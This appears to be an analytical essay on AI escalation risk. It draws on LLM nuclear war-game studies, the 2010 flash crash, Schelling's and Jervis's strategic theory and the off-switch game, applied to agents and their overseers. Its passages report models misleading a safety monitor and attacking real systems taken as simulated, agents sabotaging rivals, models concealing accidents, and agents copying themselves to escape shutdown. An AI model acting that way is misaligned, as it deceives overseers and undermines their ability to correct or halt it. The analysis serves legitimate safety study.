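Using a different model does not provide an independent check if it is given the same misleading account. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which used Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the setting was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. The command posts had the same problem in November 1979, when all their screens showed data from one computer. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 classified 79% of the evidence as real, even though they were the same model as the one that had explained it away. Because they lacked its history, they could serve as something closer to an independent sensor.

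## How language models behave in simulated crises

The evidence on how language models would behave in a nuclear crisis comes from war games, because no government has let a model run a real one. In these games, a model plays a national leader or advises one. The games can show how well models read an opponent and how readily they escalate. They are poor evidence about self-preservation, because the model acts for a state and nobody threatens to switch it off.

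The best-known early studies used models that are now obsolete. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had eight copies of one model run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. All five models tested escalated, often suddenly, and built up their forces even in scenarios that didn't begin with an attack. In rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same crisis near Taiwan to 214 national security experts and three OpenAI models. The models chose roughly half of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. They differed on the rest, but weren't always more violent. All three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let a new AI weapon do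 the targeting.

### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a much longer game for *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more warheads and the other had a larger army. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

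On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, including how credible its opponent was and how reliable its own judgement was. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000, with 0 for returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a side that gained enough territory won outright.

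Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, including a threat, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. The side that suffered the accident knew what had happened, but its opponent saw only the action. British leaders had a similar problem in August 1940, when German bombers hit London by mistake.

### Reading the opponent

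The models forecast their opponents fairly well on average, with different biases.

| Model | Average error (points) | Average bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Actions close to the announced one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 50% |

These averages are hard to interpret because the rungs are unevenly spaced. An error of 87 points is as large as the gap between a formal protest and attacks deep inside the opponent's territory, but near the top of the scale it is smaller than the step from threatening the opponent's cities to giving a final warning.

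Only Gemini clearly tended to overestimate hostility, as Jervis thought governments do. GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed. In one game, it predicted limited border probes on a turn when Claude moved nuclear weapons forward.

GPT-5.2 also misjudged why Claude behaved as it did. When little was at stake, Claude usually did what it had announced, with 84% of its low-level actions matching its statements. At higher levels of escalation, 60% to 70% of its actions went further than it had said they would. GPT-5.2 wrote that this pattern "indicates poor self-calibration". GPT-5.2 itself prioritized consistency, so it mistook a deliberate strategy for incompetence. Payne calls this projection, which means assuming that others reason as one does oneself. The error is the reverse of hostile attribution, and GPT-5.2 lost the game because of it.

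The models made the opposite mistake with accidents, treating their opponents' unintended moves as deliberate. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 described its opponent as having "a consistent escalation bias". Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86%) and affected 46 turns. The game prompted the models to consider telling the other side when a move had been unintended, but none did. Some saw an advantage in keeping quiet. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had gained a "'madman' window", because the opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably.

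Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. It is the closest the tournament came to the misreadings in the military record. However, Payne's figures imply that the models went at least 50 points beyond their announced moves roughly 105 times, and that at most 46 of those were accidents, so a model that assumed such an overshoot was deliberate would have been right more often than not.

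No model ever admitted to an accident, which made the error harder to correct. An admission might not have persuaded anyone, since a deliberate aggressor could make the same claim. But without any admissions, the models had no chance to learn whether to believe them.

### Threats without concessions

Eight of the 30 actions available to the models were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The models made about 650 moves and never chose a concession, even when they were losing badly. Their mildest action, chosen 45 times, was to return their forces to the starting line. Otherwise, they de-escalated only by using less violence than on the previous turn.

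Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents either. After a move at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time, and only 18% of the time if the move was limited nuclear use or higher. Explicit warnings of the form "if you do this, we will do that" were followed by de-escalation 27% of the time. Most of these warnings came from GPT-5.2, which often failed to carry them out. We can't tell from these rates whether threats helped a little or made things worse without knowing how often a side de-escalated when nobody had threatened it.

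The game's rules probably explain much of this. A side that gave way lost territory and received nothing for it, because the game offered no way to agree on the kind of settlement Fearon had in mind. The rules also favoured using nuclear weapons over threatening to use them. A threat against cities earned far less territory if neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon, so Payne's finding that threats needed action behind them partly reflects how he scored the game.

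The rules did not make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, even though one side was slowly losing territory throughout. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini had escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns.

### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

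Nine of the games had no time limit except the 40-turn maximum. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, the median of its highest action in each game was 175, which stands for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900, between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a final warning. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight with deadlines.

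Those numbers are small, and the six open-ended games include one that the model played against itself, counted once for each side. The measure of nuclear use is also rough. It appears to count any move scored at or above limited nuclear use. Threats against cities score higher than limited use, so some of these games may have contained only threats.

Still, the change was large, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it was responding to the deadline. On the last turn of a race for mineral deposits, it wrote that it was behind and that "there is no future turn to recover". It called nuclear use extremely dangerous, but used a nuclear weapon anyway and won. This was a correct reading of the game, because only territory counted at the deadline and nothing that might have followed a nuclear strike, such as retaliation the next day, could affect the result.

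GPT-5.2's opponents were the ones who misread the situation. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with a turn to spare, and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats just before GPT-5.2 attacked it. The record was accurate, but it came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to wait.

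Accidents turned both of those attacks on Gemini into all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", in the other. The accidents moved the first choice up one rung on the escalation ladder and the second up three, and both became attacks on the enemy's capital and population. GPT-5.2 did not choose all-out war in either game, but it deliberately escalated far enough that a single accident could start one. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war on purpose.

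Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories they came with. The open-ended games were about reassuring allies or about a rising power challenging a declining one. Two of the four deadline stories were far more alarming. In one, the enemy might launch a nuclear attack within hours, and whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other, defeat would mean the end of the government, and the prompt included the words "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to the prospect of annihilation.

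The best evidence that the deadline mattered by itself comes from the race for minerals, where GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games even though losing meant only technological and economic decline. But two games are very few, and the side ahead at the deadline took everything, which is another reason to gamble. Payne also mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated when nobody enforced the deadline. Playing every scenario many times with and without a deadline would show whether the deadline itself causes escalation.

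A deadline in these games left the models with fewer turns but no less time to think about each one.

### The same question five times

In August 2026, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, a company that builds planning software for the US military, published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faced a crisis and could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The others dealt with arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

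The researchers varied which state was deciding and added sentences to some versions. They gave each model every version five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. The models were advisers here, with no opponent and no score, and each answer was independent of the others.

In the crises, how often the models recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8% of the time for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

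GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and its use of nuclear weapons in every deadline game seems inconsistent with a figure below 2%. Part of the difference comes from counting by game, since each game gives a player many chances to use a nuclear weapon and a single use counts. Excluding the last turn of each game, only 28 of the roughly 650 moves in Payne's tournament were at or above limited nuclear use. The rest of the difference probably comes from having an opponent and a score to beat.

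Jensen and colleagues also found that the advice was unstable. A model's five answers to the same crisis prompt all agreed only 43% of the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, but on 24% of the prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this on 42% of them. An official who consulted it once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice. More consistent models were not always more cautious, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

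This instability is a reason to be careful with Payne's results too. If a model can give a different answer about a nuclear threat when someone repeats the question, a second tournament of 21 games could produce different winners.

The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and about 10% of the time for the United States. This gap may reflect differences in nuclear doctrine rather than prejudice. For example, a quarter of the answers that the researchers reviewed for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a model that expects North Korea to favor nuclear options might also overestimate the danger when asked to predict what the country will do, which the benchmark did not test.

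One set of added sentences warned that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences increased nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models did not change significantly. When the sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's recommendations changed significantly. Alarming language therefore had a modest effect on GPT-5.2 when there was no deadline and no opponent. This supports Payne's explanation indirectly, but only weakly, because a multiple-choice question is very different from a 20-turn game.

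### Are these games good evidence?

Other researchers have had trouble getting their models to escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, both played by AI. The earlier studies had led them to expect escalation, but the two sides held nuclear demonstrations and avoided war. League and Dawson then raised the stakes, for example by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. This is a sensible way to look for a breaking point, but it means that escalation in a published game may partly reflect how hard the designers pushed for it.

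The assigned roles and scenarios also make the models' behavior harder to interpret. Payne described one of his two leaders as unpredictable and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk. Gemini, which he nicknames "The Madman", wrote in that role that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, and Claude wrote much the same in the same role. In the games about rising and declining powers, the models always reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, but Claude noted in one of them that the scenario description included a statement that the opportunity might not return.

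Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. That is good evidence that the models really differ, but the script could still have produced the high level of escalation they shared.

Calling a decision a game can change what a model will do. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asked models whether to launch a nuclear attack, and several refused to answer. When the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game, all nine models took part. In that game, only one side had nuclear weapons, and launching them won immediately. A model's willingness to launch there may reveal little about what it would recommend to a real government. That is limited reassurance, because models can't reliably tell games from reality. Claude Mythos 5, for example, attacked real computer systems while treating them as part of an exercise.

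The results of a simulated crisis depend on the referee as well as the players. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that a language model often decides both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. In the game that Rivera and colleagues ran, GPT-3.5 wrote the summary of each day's consequences. Excluding a model that had never had safety training, GPT-3.5 was also one of the two players most prone to escalate. Payne avoided this problem by using fixed rules, but he built his own assumptions into them. Matlin thinks that no such game should inform military planning without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and that the best current use of open-ended games is to stress-test models that might influence decisions.

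All three of the models Payne tested have newer, more capable successors, and it isn't obvious how their results would differ. In Lamparth and colleagues' study, the oldest model, GPT-3.5, matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, while GPT-4o matched them on only nine.

The field most lacks data on people playing the same games. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players. Payne calls his models' nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but unlike the models, no leader in history has had a scoreboard. He also notes that the historical record is short, and that the human taboo on nuclear weapons might break under pressure that no crisis has yet produced.

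*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models with groups of students on four crisis exercises the students had already played at American universities. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. By the second round, the models did little better than picking at random, which would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time because each decision had three to six options.

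The models and the students both chose harsher actions in the second round. Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved up the most, while the students stayed in the middle of the range. The models kept justifying their choices in terms of stability and cooperation. An adviser that still sounds conciliatory as its recommendations become harsher could mislead a commander who reads mainly for tone. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports a similar drift in 90 simulated conflicts with older models, whose tolerance of civilian casualties was much higher in the later turns.

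These comparisons give little support to Bryan Caplan's hope for calmer machines, though students in a classroom are a poor substitute for a president. Lamparth and colleagues found another reason for doubt when they had models simulate teams of advisers. The simulated advisers agreed with each other far too easily, whereas real advisers sometimes restrain a leader by disagreeing. Describing the simulated advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths also made no significant difference to their decisions.

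### Misperception and deliberate aggression

Some of the nuclear moves in these games were deliberate escalation rather than the result of misperception. Payne made one side the aggressor in every game, with instructions to press for advantage, so players that treated their opponent as trying to take something from them were usually right. Claude went further than it had announced in order to win, and GPT-5.2 struck at the deadline because it would otherwise have lost. Perfect information about the opponent would not have prevented this escalation, and might have helped the attacker time it.

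Misperception was clearest when models mistook accidents for aggression and when they assumed that GPT-5.2 would stay passive to the end. A trusted way to report accidents might help with the first error. The second came from too much confidence in an opponent's restraint, so more reassurance would have made it worse.

The first-strike scenario is harder to classify because each side received intelligence that the other was about to launch, so the false belief came from Payne's prompt and not from a model misreading its opponent. The models responded to it differently. GPT-5.2 issued a "final" nuclear warning three turns in a row, and Gemini decided that the warnings were cover for a real attack and launched everything by the fourth turn. Claude, playing against Gemini, noted significant gaps in its intelligence and began by pulling its forces back. On the fourth turn it recognised that fear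 might be driving both sides and chose to de-escalate, and it later won by gradually raising the pressure.

However, recognising the spiral model at work did not always restrain Claude. In another game, played against a copy of itself, it wrote that the two sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral", then ordered a campaign of nuclear strikes on the grounds that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked.

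A truce like those between Anthropic's coding agents was hardly possible in Payne's game. The leaders could send each other public statements, but they had no one above them to settle the dispute, and a player that stopped competing lost.

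## What shorter decision times change

People in a crisis can run short of time in three ways. An option may disappear after a deadline. They may have too little time to think. Events may also move too fast for anyone else to step in, whether a superior, an ally or an opponent who could explain his actions.

During the Cold War alarms, officers had to save the bombers, weigh a reply and hear any explanation from Moscow, all in the few minutes before the missiles were expected to arrive.

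An AI agent may face a deadline, but it is seldom short of time to think, because a language model can write pages of reasoning while a person is still reading the alarm. Even so, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive under deadlines in Payne's war games. An agent's speed also leaves its overseers short of time. If an agent acts every five seconds and its overseer needs ten minutes to notice a problem, read the log and intervene, the agent will take another 120 actions in the meantime. Anthropic's coding agents went from the first overwritten file to sabotage, and often to a truce, within four hours.

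### A war game at machine speed

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game set in a future Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Every side had AI and autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human guidance. The designers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would cause escalation to happen as quickly.

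In a RAND wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways the people didn't expect and couldn't manage.

Where the people were also mattered. Players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had. Giving a machine more control presumably makes a threat more believable because the threat is harder to take back, but it also removes the person who might notice a mistake. The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. Instead the fighting grew until it killed people, and Wong recalled that it was "a different game after that". The study suggests that crewed ships and aircraft may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. If so, the forces that deter best are also the ones whose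 accidental loss would widen a conflict most.

All this comes from one game, which RAND calls exploratory. It shows that fast machines could cause unwanted escalation, but not how often they would. RAND ran no second game with slower machines to test whether speed was the cause. Since no military had fielded forces like these, RAND also had to assume how the machines would behave.

In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, who contributed to the study, explains more fully how speed might do harm. Commanders try to act faster than the enemy can respond. Laird thinks this is more dangerous against a nuclear power than against Iraq or Serbia, because a nuclear power's leaders need time to receive a signal, understand it and consider a way out. He also describes a problem that would remain even if the machines were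 slow. One side might reduce its attacks to make room for talks, and weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to advance.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented spiral among automated systems happened in the American stock market, where the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes their findings.

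The Greek debt crisis had already made traders nervous that day, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the group was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that tried to make its sales equal 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the group had used human traders along with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

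Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and began selling them at 2:41. This added to the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. For example, if the market trades 40,000 contracts in one minute, the program tries to sell 3,600 in the next. If the fast traders pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 80,000, the program tries to sell 7,200, even though nobody new wants to buy.

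The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes. High-frequency traders then traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, mostly with each other, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price dropped another 1.7% in roughly the same time.

The fund's program responded to trading volume, and the fast traders' programs limited how much they held, so none of them needed any belief about what the others intended. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that the fast traders behaved much as they had on the days before. Ordinary rules were enough to produce a spiral without the fear that drives escalation in the spiral model. AI agents could therefore escalate against each other even if none of them thought the others were hostile.

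Human fear did play a part in the next stage. At about 2:45, many firms' systems paused automatically because prices had moved so far, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. Prices were falling in many markets at once, so some people feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. But these markets were not independent of each other, just as the command posts' screens had not been in November 1979. Traders who profit from small price gaps had been buying E-Minis and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall from one market to the other. Many firms cut back their trading or withdrew. With hardly any buyers or sellers left for some shares, trades went through at prices as low as a penny and as high as $100,000.

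### Why five seconds was enough

At 2:45:28 a safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The pause worked even though the fund's program, which had started the fall, kept selling until about 2:51.

According to the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM), traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. This let buyers come back without new sales pushing the price down further. Five seconds is a long time for programs that trade in milliseconds, but too short for a person to work out what has happened. Nobody needed to, because no disaster had caused the fall. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee later warned that a five-second pause might be too short if major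 news broke.

The pause also applied to everyone, so no firm lost business to a rival by stopping. The pauses that firms had built into their own systems had nearly the opposite effect. Each pause was prudent on its own, but when many firms stopped buying shares at the same time, sellers had nobody to sell to.

The exchanges were also able to undo much of the damage. That evening they agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels.

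### Could there be a flash war?

Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, thinks that military systems could interact in the same way. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argues that militaries face a security dilemma over speed, but not an arms race in the usual sense, since AI research took only about 0.7% of the American defence budget in 2020. When one side automates its forces to react faster, the other has to do the same or always be slower, even if it believes that machines make worse decisions. Neither gains an advantage, and both end up with less control. Forces might act faster than their own political leaders could give orders.

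Warships have had an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles since at least the 1980s. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Scharre said that machine control could spread from this narrow task to whole fronts over several decades, and he called the danger a "flash war".

Scharre points out that a regulator can halt trading for everyone at once, but nobody can do the same to opposing militaries. This makes his comparison between markets and war more worrying. States would have to agree on a pause, and nobody could cancel a missile strike afterwards, as exchanges can cancel trades.

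The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes building automatic halts into military AI. A state could do this alone, and a halt would help if its own machines were malfunctioning. In a battle, though, its forces would stand idle while the enemy's kept firing, and weapons like those Laird describes might exploit the halt. A halt that protected both sides would need rules agreed in advance and a way to tell a real halt from a trick.

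CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* questions warnings about flash wars because researchers have done so little to test them. Weapons would also probably interact less readily than trading programs. A trading firm makes money only by trading, while most weapons spend years without firing. Ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to arrive, though travel time is less reassuring for cyberattacks, or for missile batteries already within range of each other.

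Scharre's worry about testing is better supported. Under schedule pressure, the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard. The hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. If a military rushed AI into service in the same way, more faults would remain in the system, and people would have less time to catch them because the machines act so quickly.

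AI agents working for one company are in some ways more like traders on a stock exchange than like rival states, because their overseers can halt all of them at once. Halting agents from different companies together would require a shared operator with that power, such as the owner of the marketplace where they trade. In a dispute between an agent and its overseers, however, the people who can call a halt are also a party to the dispute, so the agent might see a pause as a move against it.

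### Thinking faster and acting faster

An agent that runs ten times as fast can think longer about each action, or it can take ten times as many actions. Longer thought may prevent some mistakes, but taking more actions lets the agent act on a mistake more times before anyone finds it. If an overseer checks every ten minutes, an agent with a false belief can act on it ten times between checks at one action a minute, or 600 times at one action a second.

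Extra thought helps most with slips, such as a missed contradiction or an arithmetic error. It helps much less when the agent reasons carefully from a false belief. The vending agent that reported its daily fee to the FBI had done the arithmetic correctly, and Claude Mythos 5 often used its reasoning to explain away signs that its targets were real.

Some evidence also takes time to arrive, however quickly a system can analyze it. Stanislav Petrov later said he had thought there was a 50/50 chance that the 1983 alarm was real. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an automated system might not have treated new equipment as less reliable or a five-missile attack as strange. His interviewer suggested that a modern language model might, and she may well be right. The model could do this in seconds, but it would still have had to wait as long as Petrov for data from the ground radars, or decide without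 it.

The models in Payne's tournament could reason at length, and wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, or roughly 1,200 per move, according to Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026). Tactical nuclear weapons still featured in 95% of the games and strategic nuclear threats in 76%, as Panda and Reddie note in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026). However, Payne's count of nuclear use may include some games with only threats.

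Long deliberation therefore did not guarantee restraint. These figures cannot show whether it caused escalation, because they do not compare longer reasoning with shorter. GPT-5.2's last-turn strikes made sense under the game's rules, so more thought might only have confirmed the decision to strike. A better test would replay the same crises with different limits on how much a model could write. In some versions, the model should also receive new evidence if it waits, to separate the benefit of thinking longer from that of having more information.

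An AI agent can often wait with less risk than a duty officer could. An agent moving a company's records could keep the old database for a day before deleting it, which would do little harm and give people time to notice missing files. Overseers could require such a delay before any irreversible action. An agent that had to finish that night would have a reason to bypass the delay, so the software that carries out its commands should enforce it.

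## Would an AI agent or its overseers gain by acting first?

A side loses little by waiting if it can recover from the other's first move, but if it can't, waiting is also risky. Suppose, for example, that a householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

### Fear of the other side's fear

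In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether the fear of being attacked first feeds on itself. A burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think that way, so a small suspicion on each side seems bound to grow.

Schelling (1980) found in *The Strategy of Conflict* that mutual fear of a surprise attack doesn't grow if both sides calculate their expected payoffs. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack −0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps through error or madness. If that chance is 20% for both, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking is worth 0.4. Each side can work out that the other will also choose to hold back, so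 neither has reason to fear more than the original 20% chance of attack.

If the chance that one side will attack irrationally is above 50%, the other does better by striking first, and the first side foresees this and strikes too. Fear of the other's fear therefore either adds nothing to the risk or makes war certain. The threshold is lower when a surprise attack helps the attacker and hurts the victim more. If a surprise attack were worth 0.9 to the attacker and −0.9 to the victim, the threshold would be 10%.

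A gradual spiral is possible if fear makes people more likely to shoot even when it doesn't change what they have decided to do. The householder's hand shakes, the burglar sees it and gets nervous, and that makes the hand shake more. Schelling realised that warning systems can have the same effect even if everyone in charge is calm. A government that is more afraid of an attack will accept weaker evidence of one, so it is more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and retaliate. Its rival then has more to fear and may lower its own standard.

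Overseers face the same trade-off when they decide how unusual a command must be before a monitor halts the agent. Agents that guard shared machines against each other face it too. Schelling describes two armed watchmen who patrol the same dark building and would both be safer if they agreed to be a little slower to shoot. Some of Anthropic's coding agents did the opposite and wrote programs that automatically found and stopped a rival's programs.

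### How much trust restraint requires

Schelling's players know each other's chance of error, but an agent and its overseers would have to guess. Goldstein's stag hunt, a game about limiting a war, can be used to estimate how confident each would need to be that the other will show restraint. Each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side does better on average by showing restraint only if the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

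Let *q* be the chance that the other side holds back. Restraint is worth 0.4*q*, and attacking is worth 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), so restraint is better only if *q* is above 0.5. This threshold rises quickly as the value of a surprise attack increases.

| Payoff for attacking a restrained opponent | Confidence needed for restraint to pay |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.35 | 67% |
| 0.38 | 83% |
| 0.39 | 91% |
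| Above 0.40 | No level is enough |

In the last row, the game has become a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Salib and Goldstein describe, and trust no longer helps.

Nobody has measured these payoffs for a real agent. The difference between 0.38 and 0.42 is small, but at 0.38 overseers could avoid conflict by earning an agent's trust, while at 0.42 they would first have to reduce the payoff from attacking.

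### Attack and defence

Jervis asks whether attack is easier than defence, and whether anyone can tell them apart. The first question has two parts. One is whether countering each dollar the other side spends on attack costs more or less than a dollar, which mainly affects arms races. The other is whether a side should strike or wait with the forces it already has, which matters most in a crisis. In 1914, Europe's armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilisation, so they rushed to attack. Their navies knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications made this impossible at sea, so they prepared to defend themselves.

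An agent and its overseers are more like the armies. If the overseers shut the agent down before it has copied itself elsewhere, they win. Once it is running on machines they don't control, their shutdown command no longer stops it. It is less clear which side would need less effort to keep up with the other. The agent needs only one way out that the overseers have failed to guard, but it has to look for it on computers that they chose and can search.

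Jervis's second question has a discouraging answer, because most of the actions available to either side could be harmless or threatening.

| Action | Harmless purpose | Threatening purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Finding faults | Finding grounds for retraining |
| Retraining | Correcting an error | Replacing the agent's goal |
| Shutdown | Maintenance | Permanent removal |
| Copying itself | Protecting work from a crash | Escaping shutdown |
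| Gaining access | Reaching a file the task requires | Taking over the system |

Monitoring is the closest of the overseers' measures to being purely defensive, since reading a log doesn't stop the agent from doing anything. Overseers are also better placed than the agent to tell whether the other side's actions are defensive or hostile. They can read the agent's reasoning and rerun its decision, while the agent may see only a command to stop.

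Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and looks the same as defence. But leaders act on what they believe about that advantage, and in 1914 the armies wrongly believed that attackers had it. Trenches and machine guns favoured the defender so strongly that generals who understood this would have sent their men to their own trenches. An AI agent could also overrate its chances and attempt an escape that was bound to fail, which would still alarm its overseers.

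One of Schelling's examples suggests that a side can gain by being unable to surprise the other. Suppose one side has a 60% chance of attacking irrationally and the other, steadier side has a 20% chance. The steadier side attacks in self-defence, its opponent expects this and attacks too, and both get 0. If the steadier side could not achieve surprise, it would do better to hold back, which would give it 0.08 and its opponent even more. Similarly, an agent that visibly has no way to reach outside machines gives its overseers less reason to shut it down early, which may benefit the agent more than having that access would.

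### The off-switch game

So far, the two sides have had competing interests. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes an agent that wants whatever its overseer wants but isn't sure what that is. The agent has an action in mind and can take it in a way the overseer cannot stop, propose it and wait for her decision, or switch itself off.

Suppose the agent thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the overseer and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent waits, an overseer who knows what she wants will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the overseer chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action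 could turn out either way.

This changes if the overseer makes mistakes. In the example, waiting is still better than acting as long as she chooses wrongly less than 40% of the time. If the agent were 95% sure that the action was good, she would have to be wrong less than 5% of the time. With equal stakes like these, the agent should defer only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

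Later work explored how uncertain an agent should be. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that an overly uncertain agent will defer so often that it is hardly useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human's rationality is limited, the agent will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty, though uncertainty isn't always enough.

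The agent defers because the overseer's decision gives it information about whether the action is good. If she shuts the agent down only because she is frightened, her decision may give it no such information. Frightened overseers could therefore weaken the willingness to defer that they depend on. The result also applies only to an agent that is trying to serve its overseer, because an agent with a competing goal has no reason to welcome her correction.

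### When an agent would rather fight

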